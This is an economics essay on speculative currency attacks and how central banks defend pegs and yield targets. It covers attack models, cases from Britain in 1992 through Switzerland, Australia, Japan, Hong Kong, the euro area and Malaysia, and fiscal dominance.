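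Suppose the government would like a currency 3 percent weaker than the peg, perhaps because unemployment is high. If traders expect the peg to hold, this gap is the only strain on the government. If they expect a 3 percent devaluation, they also demand higher interest rates for holding the currency, which hurts borrowers. In the simplest case, the expected devaluation adds as much strain as the gap, so the total rises from 3 to 6. The model squares this total because large strains do disproportionately more harm, so keeping the peg does 9 units of harm in calm conditions and 36 under attack. If breaking the promise to hold the peg does 20 units of harm, the government will keep the peg unless traders expect a devaluation.

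| Devaluation the government would like | Cost if traders expect the peg to hold | Cost if traders expect a devaluation | Outcome when breaking the promise costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 4 | 16 | The peg holds |
| 3 percent | 9 | 36 | Depends on what traders expect |
| 5 percent | 25 | 100 | The peg falls |

This calculation includes neither foreign reserves nor the size of the market, and a small country with a small currency market would face the same interest rates. Even a government that could borrow unlimited foreign currency could still abandon its peg.

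Danielsson lists doubts about models with two possible outcomes: nobody has convincingly explained what makes traders switch from one expectation to the other, and most attacks come after a country's economy has already weakened, which would be odd if they depended only on mood. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, add that European pegs had been vulnerable for at least two years before 1992. A self-fulfilling attack could have happened at any point in that time, so the theory doesn't explain why the attack came in September 1992.

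### Slightly different information

Morris and Shin traced the problem to a seemingly harmless assumption in Obstfeld's example, that both traders know exactly how much the central bank will spend, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. They changed only that assumption, building a model in which many small traders each get a slightly inaccurate reading of the strength of the economy, and their readings can differ.

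Suppose strength runs from 0 to 100, the government abandons the peg below 20 even if nobody attacks, and each trader's reading of strength is off by at most 1 point. A trader who reads 22 knows that strength is at least 21, so the peg could survive. But another trader may have read 20 and can't rule out 19. A trader who reads 24 can be sure that all the others know the peg could survive, but not that they all know this about each other. With higher readings, the same doubt still arises, but after more steps of reasoning about what others know.

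This small doubt spreads from traders with very low readings, who sell because they expect the peg to fall anyway. Traders with slightly higher readings know that some others are in that position, which makes selling attractive to them too, and their selling in turn affects traders with readings a little higher still. When the economy is very strong, however, the currency would hardly fall even without the peg, so selling would lose money and nobody sells. Traders with readings just below that level expect little selling by others, so they hold too. The two chains of reasoning meet at one level of economic strength, below which the peg falls and above which it survives.

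The position of that threshold depends on the trader whose reading lies exactly on it. She has no idea whether most others have read higher or lower. For her, any share of them selling, from none to all, is equally likely. If breaking the peg takes a share s of all the speculators' funds, she puts the chance of success at 1 − s. She sells if

(1 − s) × g > c

where g is the gain if the peg breaks and c is the cost of selling, which she pays either way.

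The inequality above is Heinemann's (2000) correction to the formula in the original paper. Morris and Shin gave the threshold trader even odds of success whatever the value of s, and concluded that the speculators' total wealth hardly matters when their information is precise. Heinemann's comment on their paper, which has the same main title, *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, showed that this is right only when s is one half.

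With the correction, the outcome again depends on the size of the market. Suppose the authorities will spend up to 30 and the speculators have 40, so that s is 0.75. If selling costs 30 percent of the possible gain, the threshold trader needs a 30 percent chance of success but has only 25 percent, and the peg holds. If the speculators' funds grow to 80 and nothing else changes, s falls to 0.375, the trader's chance rises to 62.5 percent, and the peg breaks without any change in mood. By the same reasoning, Heinemann finds that controls on moving money, like those most ERM members had removed, protect a peg even when everyone can see the state of the economy fairly clearly.

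With interest costs as small as sterling's, a trader at the threshold sells unless breaking the peg would require more than 99 percent of all speculative funds. This figure is based on the assumption that traders decide once and at the same moment. In practice, they can wait a day and watch what others do.

Morris and Shin's lesson for officials was more about publicity than money. They attributed the effect of the $40 billion American rescue plan for Mexico mostly to how public it was. A prominent announcement gives every trader the same information and lets each see that the others have it. Chamley's model supports nearly the opposite tactic. The central bank buys its currency secretly so that traders learn less about whether others are selling. A central bank could follow both recommendations by publicizing good news and hiding signs of selling, but traders will be less likely to believe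 its good news if they know it hides bad news.

The single threshold depends on traders' private information being precise enough relative to public information, which includes market prices. If traders could learn nearly everything from prices, Obstfeld's two outcomes could return. Tarashev (2004) lets the market set the interest rate inside the model and finds that a single outcome can still survive, because the rate also changes what each trader stands to gain. AI traders that interpret the same data in the same way would have fewer of the private differences that the argument requires.

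### Does one large trader change the result?

After 1992, many people credited or blamed George Soros for the fall of the pound. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) adds a large trader to the Morris–Shin model. This trader controls part of the speculators' funds while the total stays the same, so the model isolates the effect of putting money in one person's hands.

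Suppose selling costs 40 percent of the possible gain. With small traders only, and very precise information, the peg falls whenever breaking it takes less than 60 percent of the funds. Now give one trader a quarter of the money. If he is far better informed than the rest, the figure rises from 60 to 70 percent. If he is far worse informed, it stays at 60. In general, with a cost t (as a share of the gain) and a large trader who has a share λ of the funds, the peg falls below

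1 − t + λt

when he is far better informed, and below 1 − t when he is far worse informed and λ is no larger than t.

Much of a large trader's influence comes through small traders, who become more willing to sell because they expect him, being well informed, to sell when the peg is weak enough to break. His effect is much greater if he trades first and lets everyone know, because the others no longer have to guess what he will do. This is a reason to doubt that making big investors disclose their positions would calm a market, as regulators hoped at the time.

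The formula also suggests that Soros mattered less than his reputation implies. A large trader adds λt, which falls as selling gets cheaper. For sterling, t was about 0.01, so a well-informed trader who controlled a quarter of all speculative funds would raise the figure only from 99 to 99.25 percent. Small traders would already have attacked almost any peg they could break. Soros could still have affected the timing, especially if others knew what he was doing.

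Evidence from other crises is also mixed. Corsetti and colleagues cite a 1998 International Monetary Fund study which concluded that hedge funds in Asia had followed other investors rather than led them. Two years later, a group set up by the Financial Stability Forum looked at the same crisis and could not agree on whether manipulation by large traders had been pivotal.

### Which model fits 1992?

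Krugman's original model fits Britain badly. In *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?* (1996), he accepts that Britain and Italy faced a trade-off, not a sharp limit on their foreign reserves. Britain's reserves, net of borrowing, went well below zero. Feenstra and Taylor similarly argue that most of the European countries under attack were unlikely to print money to cover deficits.

The aftermath of the exit is better evidence, because the models make different predictions about it. If money printing had broken the peg, inflation should have followed, but British inflation stayed low. The exchange rate should also not have jumped. Mínguez-Afonso (2006) notes in *Imperfect Common Knowledge in First Generation Models of Currency Crises* that the collapse causes no sudden change in the currency's value in the standard first-generation model, since traders who foresee a jump will act before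 it. But the pound lost between about 10 and 19 percent against the mark. Mínguez-Afonso can produce a jump by making traders uncertain how long the central bank will defend the peg, but that moves the model towards Obstfeld's, in which the outcome depends on the government's willingness to defend it.

Obstfeld's model of a reluctant government fits much better. It explains why interest rate cuts quickly followed the exit and why borrowed foreign currency failed to save the peg.

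It is much harder to tell whether the attack was self-fulfilling in Obstfeld's sense or whether Britain had fallen below a threshold like the one in Morris and Shin's model. Krugman argued in 1996 that if a peg is visibly weakening and must end eventually, traders will attack as soon as they can succeed, so market mood matters little. But European pegs had been vulnerable for two years before the attack, which is evidence against his argument. By 1999, after the Asian crisis, he had changed his mind about the wider dispute: "I was wrong; Maury Obstfeld was right".

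Those two years are easier to explain if attacks start at a threshold. Britain's position got worse during 1992 and may have crossed the threshold in September. Danielsson observes that traders attacked the weakest countries first, which is what a threshold would produce. Schlesinger's interview can support either view. It was public, so every trader could have learned from it at once that the others were about to sell. But the first reports were only a summary, which traders could reasonably have read in different ways. Morris and Shin argue that ambiguous news of this kind can set off an attack even if no investor learns anything about the economy from it.

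France kept its peg, but its case fits either explanation. Its stronger commitment and German help may have put it above the threshold, or traders may have stopped expecting one another to sell once its referendum had passed. A cleaner test would compare two countries with equally weak economies, equally reluctant governments and the same outside support, only one of which came under attack.

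## Later defences that failed and defences that held

No pair of countries quite meets those conditions, but other defences show that central banks can lose even when they cannot run out of money. The Swiss and Australian central banks both gave up defences that required them only to pay out money they could create.

### Switzerland's floor under the euro

Investors buy Swiss francs when they are frightened. Between August 2007 and August 2011 the franc rose about 40 percent against other currencies, adjusted for inflation, which made Swiss exports expensive and threatened to push prices down at home. The Swiss National Bank (SNB) had already cut its policy rate to almost zero. On 6 September 2011 it promised that a euro would cost at least 1.20 francs and that it would buy foreign currency "in unlimited quantities" to keep it there. The franc immediately lost about 8 percent, according to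 Reuters' *SNB draws line in the sand to weaken franc* (2011).

Unlike Britain in 1992, the SNB could create the money it needed to defend its promise. It bought 188 billion francs' worth of foreign currency in 2012, during the worst of the euro area's debt crisis, and none in 2013, because traders believed the promise.

Pressure on the franc returned in late 2014. Investors expected American interest rates to rise and the European Central Bank (ECB) to ease its policy further, so the euro fell against the dollar and the franc moved towards its limit against the euro. A financial crisis in Russia then led investors to put more money into francs. The SNB bought large amounts of foreign currency and announced that it would charge banks 0.25 percent a year on their deposits. The pressure eased briefly but returned in January 2015. On 15 January the SNB dropped the floor, and the franc jumped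 within minutes. It soon settled near one to the euro.

Thomas Jordan, the SNB's chairman, gave the reasons in two speeches. In *Switzerland at the heart of Europe*, Jordan (2015) told an audience in Brussels that speculators could easily have made the SNB's balance sheet double within a few months, and that the bank would then have had to give up anyway. In *The Swiss National Bank's monetary policy*, Jordan (2015) told shareholders that the balance sheet might have grown to several times Swiss GDP. Francs created to buy euros remain after the purchase, and he feared that the bank could not easily withdraw so many of them when it next needed to raise interest rates.

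If the SNB buys 100 billion francs' worth of euros at 1.20 francs each and the euro then falls to 1.00, it loses about 17 billion francs. Its balance sheet at the end of 2014 was about 560 billion francs. If it had doubled that by buying euros and then abandoned the floor, the same fall would have added a loss of about 93 billion francs, or roughly a seventh of a year's GDP.

A loss of that size would bankrupt an ordinary company, but a central bank pays its bills in money it creates. The SNB's later experience is a fair test of Jordan's fears, because it kept buying foreign currency after 2015 to restrain the franc. By the end of 2021 its balance sheet exceeded 1 trillion francs. In 2022 it lost about 132 billion francs, the largest loss in its history, yet it raised interest rates that year without difficulty. So it kept control of Swiss monetary policy even with a balance sheet nearly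 twice as large. But that growth took seven years, and nobody knows how the SNB would have coped with the same growth in a few months, or with a balance sheet several times GDP. On this evidence, the SNB stopped in 2015 well before it reached any physical limit.

The promise did gain time. The Swiss floor lasted forty months, compared with the two months Sweden gained with its 500 percent interest rate. Swiss output grew by about 2 percent a year in the floor's last two years, and Jordan argued that firms had used the period to adjust.

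The way the floor ended also did harm that is harder to measure, because traders who saw it will discount what officials say the next time. Treasury & Risk (2015) reported that Jordan called the floor "absolutely central" on 5 January and that his deputy called it a "pillar" of policy on 13 January. None of 22 economists surveyed that week expected the SNB to drop it in 2015. Jordan argues that any hint would have started a run, and he later said in Central Banking's *Shock end to euro floor avoided ‘enormous’ speculative attack, says SNB’s Jordan* that keeping the floor would have meant facing an enormous attack. He is probably right about the hint, but that means officials who defend a price must sound equally certain whether they mean to hold it for ten years or two days.

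### Australia's three-year yield

In March 2020, as the pandemic closed the economy, the Reserve Bank of Australia tried to fix the price of three-year government bonds. It announced that their yield would be about 0.25 percent, the same as its policy rate. It chose three years because many Australian loans have rates fixed for about that long. To hold the yield down, it had to buy the bonds whenever their price fell.

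For a long time the bank's promise was mostly enough to hold the yield down. The yield fell by 0.24 percentage points on the day of the announcement. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the Yield Target*, the bank spent about A$36 billion on the target in twenty months, against A$281 billion on a separate programme of regular bond purchases. It went for months without buying anything for the target. In November 2020 it lowered the target to 0.10 percent, which by then applied to a bond maturing in April 2024. Most investors took this as a commitment to keep the yield there until that date.

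Traders tested the Reserve Bank of Australia's three-year yield target in February 2021, when good news about vaccines raised yields around the world. The bank bought A$7 billion of bonds. It also raised its fee for lending the target bond, which made it more expensive to bet against the bond, since traders had to borrow one to sell. The yield went back to 0.10 percent, but other three-year interest rates did not come back down with it. The swap rate, which reflects where traders expect the policy rate to go, had begun to rise separately from the bond yield, and Australian banks use the swap rate to price fixed-rate loans.

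The Reserve Bank of Australia abandoned its yield target within a week of unexpectedly high inflation figures. Published on Wednesday 27 October 2021, they showed underlying inflation at 2.1 percent, inside the bank's 2 to 3 percent target range but above forecasts. The bank normally announced its bond purchases at 11:15 a.m., but it made no announcement at that time on Thursday or Friday. By Friday's close, the yield had risen from 0.24 to 0.77 percent. The governor, Philip Lowe, said afterwards that he could either wait a few days for his board or buy in a thin market to defend "a target that was losing credibility". He waited, and the board ended the yield target on 2 November.

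The bank could have gone on buying the April 2024 bond until it had complete control of the price. It already owned around 60 percent and could have created the money to buy the rest. But the bond's yield mattered only because it was supposed to hold down what Australians paid on their loans, and by October it no longer did. The review cites research by David Lucca and Jonathan Wright, who found that by 2021 the target's effect on wider borrowing costs had become "super narrow".

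The central bank had also stopped believing the forecast behind the promise. Its staff now expected higher inflation and lower unemployment, and six months later the board raised the policy rate. The sellers in October were mostly ordinary owners of the bond, who could earn much more by switching to one with a slightly longer maturity. Nobody was borrowing the bond from the central bank at the time, so the higher lending fee had little effect.

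The target cost the bank an estimated A$1 billion to A$2 billion, a small sum beside its other pandemic programmes, and damaged its reputation. Both losses could have been smaller. In September 2021 the yield was about 0.01 percent, well below the target, and the bank could have dropped its promise with little fuss. Senior staff had discussed doing so in July. The review acknowledges that an earlier end would have been better, and an outside assessment, *Monetary Policy Tools with Near Zero Policy Rates* (Orphanides, 2023), also concludes that the bank removed its support too late. This is easier to see now than it was during that winter's lockdowns in Sydney and Melbourne. Still, the difficulty seems general, because a price promise is easiest to withdraw when nobody is testing it, and that is also when officials see least reason to withdraw it.

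The bank says the target lowered borrowing costs, and three-year fixed mortgage rates did fall unusually far. But it admits it can't separate the target's effect from the effect of the A$188 billion in cheap loans it made to banks over the same period.

### Japan's slower retreat

The Bank of Japan held a yield for much longer. In September 2016 it promised to keep the ten-year government bond yield at about zero, and over the next few years it let the yield move by up to 0.25 percentage points either side. When interest rates rose abroad in 2022, investors sold Japanese bonds because they expected that the bank would have to let yields rise too. In December it widened the band to 0.5 points either side. Investors kept selling, reasoning that a bank that had moved once would move again. In January 2023 the Bank of Japan had to buy about ¥23.7 trillion of bonds (some $180 billion), several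 times what Australia spent on its target in total.

The Bank of Japan raised the effective limit on the ten-year government bond yield to 1 percent in July 2023, loosened that limit in October, and ended the policy in March 2024, when the yield was about 0.75 percent. The bond market barely moved that day because the cap was already above the market yield.

The Bank of Japan also had unlimited money to defend its cap on bond yields, but the defence caused other problems. Low Japanese yields weakened the yen so much that the government spent foreign reserves to support it in 2022. The bank also came to own about half of all Japanese government bonds, which left too few in private hands for the market to work normally. Whether the cap was a success depends on what one thinks it was for. It kept borrowing cheap for seven years, and the bank chose how quickly to abandon it, though not entirely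 when.

### Hong Kong buys the other half of the bet

Hong Kong successfully defended its currency in 1997 with a limited pool of money. The Hong Kong dollar is pegged at about HK$7.80 to the US dollar, and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) can issue local money only against US dollars. When people sell Hong Kong dollars to the HKMA, banks' settlement balances shrink automatically. Those balances were normally only HK$2 billion to HK$3 billion at the time, so even modest selling made them scarce. On 23 October, the overnight interest rate reached almost 300 percent, and the speculators retreated.

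The speculators came back in August 1998 with a better plan. Norman Chan, who ran the defence, describes it in HKMA's *Asian Financial Crisis* (2019). In the quiet months beforehand, they had borrowed about HK$30 billion, so that a later jump in interest rates would cost them little. They had also sold futures on the Hang Seng share index. The seller of one contract gains HK$50 for each point the index falls. A fund that sold 10,000 contracts at 6,660, roughly where the index stood in mid-August, would make HK$1.3 billion if the index fell to 4,000, the level Chan believed they were aiming for.

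With both bets in place, a speculator could profit even if the peg held. Selling Hong Kong dollars would automatically push up interest rates, the defence that had worked in 1997. Higher rates would push down share prices, and the speculator would profit on the futures.

So the authorities bought shares. On Friday 14 August, Chan met the heads of the three largest stockbrokers, asked them to switch off their phones, and told them to open accounts for the HKMA, which had never bought shares in Hong Kong. The index rose by 8.5 percent that day. Over ten trading days the HKMA bought HK$118 billion of shares (about US$15 billion), according to the second part of the HKMA's *Asian Financial Crisis* (2019). It also bought index futures. On the last day, 28 August, HK$79 billion of shares were traded, about twenty times the normal daily turnover that July, and the HKMA was almost the only buyer.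 The index closed 18 percent above its level when the buying began.

The purchases used 18 percent of the Exchange Fund, the pool of assets that backs the currency. At the pace of 28 August, the rest would have lasted about seven more trading days. China's premier had publicly offered his government's foreign reserves as well, but this defence could have run out of money, unlike the Swiss or Australian ones.

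The purchases may not have ended the attack on their own, either. More than 100,000 futures contracts were still open after 28 August, and Chan wondered whether the speculators would return. Russia had defaulted on its debt on 17 August. Many of the same funds held Russian bonds, and when their banks withdrew credit, they had to close bets everywhere, including in Hong Kong. By the end of October they had mostly gone. In September the HKMA had also changed its rules to make the currency harder to squeeze. I think the purchases kept share prices up until the funds ran into trouble elsewhere, and that without the Russian default a second attack would have been quite likely.

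Critics objected that a government famous for free markets had propped up share prices. Webb-site's *Government Stock Market Intervention* (1999) pointed out that shares had already fallen by more than half after a bubble burst, and that "one man's 'trading' is another man's 'speculation'". Nearly all the evidence of manipulation comes from the officials who acted on it. The shares turned out to be a good purchase. By 2002 the Exchange Fund had received HK$140 billion from selling them gradually to the public and still held HK$51 billion of Hong Kong shares. A worldwide rise in share prices helped, so the profit is weak evidence that the August 1998 prices were wrong.

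### The euro area's unused promise

In July 2012 the Spanish government was paying more than 7 percent to borrow for ten years. Investors feared that Spain and Italy might default or leave the euro, so they demanded high yields, and the high yields made default more likely. A government that refinances €100 billion of debt at a yield two percentage points higher pays an extra €2 billion a year. The two countries' position resembled that of Obstfeld's currency peg, which survives or falls depending on which outcome traders expect.

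On 26 July 2012 the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, told an investment conference in London that the bank would do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro". DW's *ECB policy u-turn* (2013) notes that he first said "within our mandate", words that journalists often left out. The details followed on 6 September in the ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012). The bank would buy a government's bonds, mainly those with one to three years left to run, and set no limit in advance on the amount. The government would have to accept the conditions of a European rescue programme, and the purchases would stop if it broke them.

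No government ever applied for the ECB's bond purchases, but yields fell anyway. *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements* (Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza, 2014) used daily bond yields from 2007 to early 2013 to estimate the effect of the three announcements that summer, counting the day of each and the day after. It controlled for surprises in 151 kinds of economic data to separate the ECB's effect from that of other news. Across those few days, Italian and Spanish yields fell by about 2 percentage points on two-year bonds and about 1 point on ten-year bonds, while German and French yields barely moved. The fall did not reverse when the window was extended to five days.

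Two of the three economists worked at the ECB, but the pattern is convincing because yields fell most in the two countries in danger, and on the maturities that the ECB had said it would buy. Under an earlier programme, which began in 2010, the ECB had bought only limited amounts of bonds, so sellers could hope to outlast it. At the end of 2012 it still held €218 billion of these bonds at face value, nearly half of them Italian, according to RTÉ's *Nearly half of ECB's bond holdings from Italy*. Other researchers found that those purchases had lowered yields, but they had not ended the crisis.

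The promise was never used, so nobody knows how it would have worked in practice. A government might have refused the conditions, or accepted them and then broken them. The ECB would then have had to choose between its threat to stop buying and its promise to save the euro. Opponents also challenged the programme in Germany's constitutional court, and the EU's highest court did not uphold it until 2015. Although the ECB could create as many euros as it liked, it could keep its promise only if governments and judges let it.

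### Changing who may sell

A government can also restrict selling by law. By the summer of 1998 Malaysia was in recession, and its currency, the ringgit, had been under pressure for a year. Much of the selling went through Singapore, where speculators borrowed ringgit at high interest rates and sold them for dollars. On 1 September Malaysia required all ringgit sales to go through approved domestic firms, ordered holders of ringgit abroad to bring them back, and barred foreigners from taking their investments out of the country for a year. The controls exempted trade and long-term foreign investment in businesses. Malaysia then fixed the ringgit at 3.80 to the dollar, about 10 percent stronger than it had been trading, and cut interest rates.

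In the models' terms, Malaysia's capital controls effectively cut the funds speculators could use in an attack. Kaplan and Rodrik (2002), in *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?*, found no black market in foreign currency, and International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff found few attempts at evasion. Malaysia's foreign reserves rose, and the peg lasted until 2005.

Economists have not settled whether the controls left Malaysia's economy better off. Its output fell by 7.5 percent in 1998 and grew by 5.4 percent in 1999. But South Korea and Thailand, which borrowed from the IMF and left their markets open, recovered at the same time. When all three recoveries are measured from 1 September 1998, Malaysia's is generally weaker.

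Kaplan and Rodrik think it is wrong to compare the three countries over the same dates. Korea had gone to the IMF in November 1997 and Thailand that summer, so by September 1998, when Malaysia imposed its controls, both were through the worst, while Malaysia was still under attack. They therefore compare Malaysia after its controls with the other two after their IMF loans, adjusting for the improvement in the world economy between those times. On that comparison, Malaysia did better on almost every measure, including jobs, wages and inflation.

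The argument depends on whether Malaysia was still in crisis when the controls began. Kaplan and Rodrik say that ringgit deposits abroad were paying 20 to 40 percent, a sign that traders expected the currency to fall further. Dornbusch (2002), in *Malaysia's Crisis*, counters that those rates had dropped to around 10 percent by August and shot up to 28 percent only on the day the controls began. If so, the pressure was already easing, as it was elsewhere in Asia, and the American interest rate cuts that autumn would have helped Malaysia in any case. Dornbusch also notes that Malaysia had entered the crisis with less short-term foreign debt than its neighbours. He concludes that neither the benefits nor the harm of the controls have been proven.

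Later work tends to support his view. Hood (2000), in *Malaysian Capital Controls*, observes that most of the foreign money had left before the controls arrived. Tamirisa, Johnson and colleagues (2006), in *Malaysian Capital Controls*, found neither major benefits nor major costs, although investors expected firms with political connections to gain. The prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamad, dismissed his main rival within about a day of imposing the controls. The controls seem to have defended the exchange rate without bringing the disaster that many foreign analysts predicted, but they may have made little difference to the recovery.

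Britain in 1952 had far broader controls. The pound was pegged at $2.80, and British residents needed permission to buy foreign currency. In the first quarter of that year the country's foreign reserves fell by roughly $600 million, to about $1.7 billion, but the peg held. The government also cut imports and raised the policy rate to 4 percent in March 1952. Naef contrasts 1952 with 1992 to show how far the market had outgrown the Bank of England, but the law had changed as well. Until Margaret Thatcher's government abolished exchange controls in 1979, most owners of pounds could not legally join an attack on the currency.

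Controls did not prevent Britain from having to devalue the pound in 1949 and again in 1967. Foreigners still held large sums in pounds, and importers and exporters could hurry or delay their payments, which moves a lot of money when businesses across a whole country do it.

### The cases compared

| Case | Promise | Spent in its defence | What limited the defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
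| Switzerland, 2011–15 | At least 1.20 francs to the euro | CHF 188 billion in 2012 alone | Fear of an unmanageable balance sheet | Dropped without warning |
| Australia, 2020–21 | Three-year yield of 0.25, later 0.10 percent | A$36 billion | The bank no longer believed its forecast, and loan rates had stopped following the target | Dropped after a disorderly week |
| Japan, 2016–24 | Ten-year yield near zero | About ¥23.7 trillion in January 2023 alone | A weak yen and a distorted bond market | Loosened in steps, then dropped |
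| Hong Kong, 1998 | HK$7.80 to the US dollar | HK$118 billion on shares | A finite fund, with 82 percent left | Held |
| Euro area, 2012 | Bond purchases with no preset limit | Nothing | Law, and the conditions for help | Yields fell, promise never tested |
| Malaysia, 1998 | 3.80 ringgit to the dollar | Little; foreign reserves rose | Foreign investors' trust | Held until 2005 |
| Britain, 1952 | $2.80 to the pound | About $600 million in one quarter | Foreign reserves, protected by controls | Held until 1967 |

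None of the three central banks that gave up had run out of money. The two defences in which money could have run out, Hong Kong's and Britain's in 1952, both held. These cases are enough to reject the simple version of the idea that defences fail because the central bank runs out of money, though a shortage of foreign reserves has ended other pegs, including those in the countries Krugman had in mind in 1979.

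The defences that held also had help from outside the central bank. Hong Kong's government decided to buy shares and had Beijing's support, the ECB relied on a rescue fund that governments had set up, and Malaysia and Britain used the law. The Swiss and Australian central banks made and withdrew their promises alone. Seven cases can't establish a rule, but France's successful defence in 1992, with German help, fits the pattern.

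### Defences that nobody remembers

These cases were chosen because they are famous, and central banks become famous mostly by losing or nearly losing. Few people outside Denmark remember how it defended the krone's peg to the euro in early 2015. When Switzerland abandoned its cap on the franc, investors bought kroner, hoping Denmark would be next. Denmark's central bank bought about 275 billion kroner of foreign currency in January and February, more than a tenth of a year's GDP, and cut its deposit rate to minus 0.75 percent. The government stopped issuing bonds so that foreigners would have less to buy. By spring investors were moving money out again, and the peg had not moved.

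Denmark and Switzerland faced the same ECB policy in the same weeks, and neither central bank was short of money, because each could create the currency it had to sell. The Danes had pegged their currency for more than thirty years and had a formal agreement with the ECB, while the SNB had always described its floor as temporary. The Danish peg was also set at a rate that suited the economy, while the Swiss floor held down a currency that investors badly wanted. The market for francs is also several times larger than the market for kroner. It isn't possible to say which of these differences mattered most.

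Studies of many episodes are a better guide than famous cases, though their results differ a good deal. *When Is Foreign Exchange Intervention Effective?* (Fratzscher et al., 2019) uses daily data on currency purchases and sales by 33 countries from 1995 to 2011. By some measures, more than 80 percent of interventions succeeded. They worked well for smoothing the exchange rate and keeping it inside a narrow band. Moving a floating currency to a new level was harder and took large, public operations backed by official statements.

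The success rate of currency interventions depends heavily on how success is defined. Suppose a central bank buys its currency only after a day that ranks among the worst tenth, and counts the purchase as a success if the currency falls less the next day. If daily changes were random, at least nine in ten purchases would count as successes even if they had no effect. A success rate is therefore weak evidence that intervention works unless it is compared with the rate on similar days when the central bank did nothing.

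In *Blowing against the Wind?*, a separate study of the Bank of England's operations, Naef tried to exclude exchange-rate movements that the day's news could explain. He found that in adverse conditions the Bank influenced the rate in only 8 percent of cases. The gap between 80 and 8 percent comes partly from different countries and periods, but mostly from a stricter test. It is also much harder to move a rate against strong market pressure than to smooth a quiet market.

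High interest rates have a similarly unclear record. Kraay (2003), in *Do High Interest Rates Defend Currencies During Speculative Attacks?*, compared failed and successful attacks in a large sample of rich and poor countries. He found no systematic link between raising interest rates and whether the peg survived. This could mean that high rates don't help, or that governments raise them most when they are already losing, which could hide any benefit.

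Even these studies miss the most successful defences. They count days on which a central bank traded or a currency came under attack. If traders are sure that a central bank will win, they don't attack, so there is nothing to count. The ECB's promise is visible only because a crisis was already under way when Draghi made it. If the ECB had convincingly made the same commitment in 2009, it might not have shown up in the data.

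## Fiscal dominance: when government debt decides monetary policy

In the cases so far, central banks gave way to people selling a currency or a bond. A central bank can also give way to its own government. Under fiscal dominance, the government's need to finance its debt determines monetary policy. The central bank still formally controls the policy rate, but it keeps the rate lower than needed to control inflation because the government could not comfortably pay higher interest.

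Pressure on the central bank can build through the bond market. Governments rarely pay off their debt and instead replace maturing bonds with new ones, at whatever yield investors demand that day. If investors start to doubt the government's finances or expect inflation, they demand a higher yield. Ministers then have to cover the extra interest through taxes, spending cuts or further borrowing, and a lower policy rate begins to look like the easiest solution. This can happen without a speculative attack. Fragile banks and investment funds can put similar pressure on a central bank, but under fiscal dominance the borrower in difficulty is the state.

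### How interest rates act on government debt

Economists measure a government's debt against GDP, the value of a year's output, because that is roughly what the government can tax. Over a year, approximately:

change in debt ratio = (r − g) × debt ratio + primary deficit

Here r is the average interest rate on the debt and g is the growth rate of GDP, both including inflation. The primary deficit is government spending excluding interest, minus revenue, as a share of GDP.

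Suppose a government's debt equals 100 percent of GDP. If the average interest rate it pays rises from 3 to 4 percent, its annual interest bill rises from 3 to 4 percent of GDP. In the United States, where GDP is roughly $32 trillion, that increase would be about $320 billion a year.

The cost rises gradually, because most bonds pay the same interest until they mature. If a fifth of the debt matures each year and the government replaces it at rates one point higher, the extra cost is 0.2 percent of GDP after one year, 0.4 percent after two, and the full 1 percent after five. If a government borrows for shorter periods, a rate rise increases its interest costs sooner.

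Small differences between r and g add up. The table starts with debt at 100 percent of GDP and assumes a primary deficit of 3 percent of GDP every year.

| r − g | Debt after ten years | What would have kept debt at 100 percent |
|---|---|---|
| −1 point | 119 percent of GDP | Primary deficit of 1 percent of GDP |
| 0 | 130 percent | Primary balance |
| +1 point | 142 percent | Primary surplus of 1 percent of GDP |

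A central bank that fights inflation makes this arithmetic worse by raising r and lowering g, since lower inflation and weaker spending slow the growth of GDP in money terms. Surprise inflation reduces debt relative to GDP. If prices rise 5 percent more than lenders expected, GDP in money terms rises with them while payments on existing bonds stay fixed, so debt of 100 percent of GDP shrinks to about 95 percent. The lenders bear the loss, and they will probably ask for a higher yield next time.

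### Tight money now, more inflation later

Sargent and Wallace (1981), in *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*, used this arithmetic to argue that a central bank may be able to choose when inflation comes but not whether it comes. In their model, the government's future deficits are fixed, and it can cover them by selling bonds or by having the central bank create money. The interest rate on government debt is higher than the economy's growth rate, and people will hold only a limited amount of that debt.

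If the central bank creates little money today, the government has to sell more bonds, and then still more to pay the interest on them. Once investors will hold no more government debt, the central bank has to create enough money to cover both the deficit and an interest bill that is larger than it would have been under looser policy.

Suppose debt is 100 percent of GDP, r is 2 points above g, and the primary deficit is 1 percent of GDP. Keeping the debt ratio steady then requires new money worth 3 percent of GDP a year. The table compares a central bank that creates this money from the start with one that refuses to do so for ten years, by which time the debt has reached its limit.

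| | Money created each year, first ten years | Debt after ten years | Money created each year from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose from the start | 3 percent of GDP | 100 percent of GDP | 3 percent of GDP |
| Tight for ten years | None | 133 percent of GDP | 3.7 percent of GDP |

If people hold central bank money worth 10 percent of GDP, the loose policy makes the stock of money grow by about 30 percent a year. After the tight decade, it has to grow by about 37 percent a year indefinitely. People who see this coming may hold less money now because it will lose value later, and prices rise as they spend it. In what economists call the paper's "spectacular" example, tight money raises inflation immediately. In *Recalculating Sargent and Wallace's “Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic”*, Werning (2024) rebuilt the model with interest rates as the central bank's instrument, which is closer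 to how central banks work, and found a variant that strengthens the conclusions.

The argument depends on the interest rate on government debt (r) exceeding the economy's growth rate (g). When growth is faster, a government can run a modest primary deficit forever and its ratio of debt to GDP will still stabilize, so the central bank never has to create money to cover the debt. Growth has exceeded the interest rate in rich countries for long stretches of the past eighty years, but they can't count on this continuing, partly because investors may demand higher yields as the debt grows.

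The outcome also depends on who moves first. Buiter, in *Comment on T.J. Sargent and N. Wallace*, points out that in the model the government moves first, setting its deficits and sticking to them, and the central bank has to adapt. If the central bank instead moved first and could commit itself never to finance the government, ministers would have to cut the deficit or default.

Since 1981, central banks have started paying interest on settlement balances, so creating balances to buy government bonds doesn't make the state's debt free. It replaces a bond that pays a fixed rate with a balance that pays roughly the policy rate. Only banknotes still cost the state nothing in interest. The government therefore gains much less from money creation itself, and gains a great deal from a low policy rate. In a modern economy, fiscal dominance would probably look more like a central bank committee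 repeatedly finding reasons to delay raising interest rates than like large-scale money creation.

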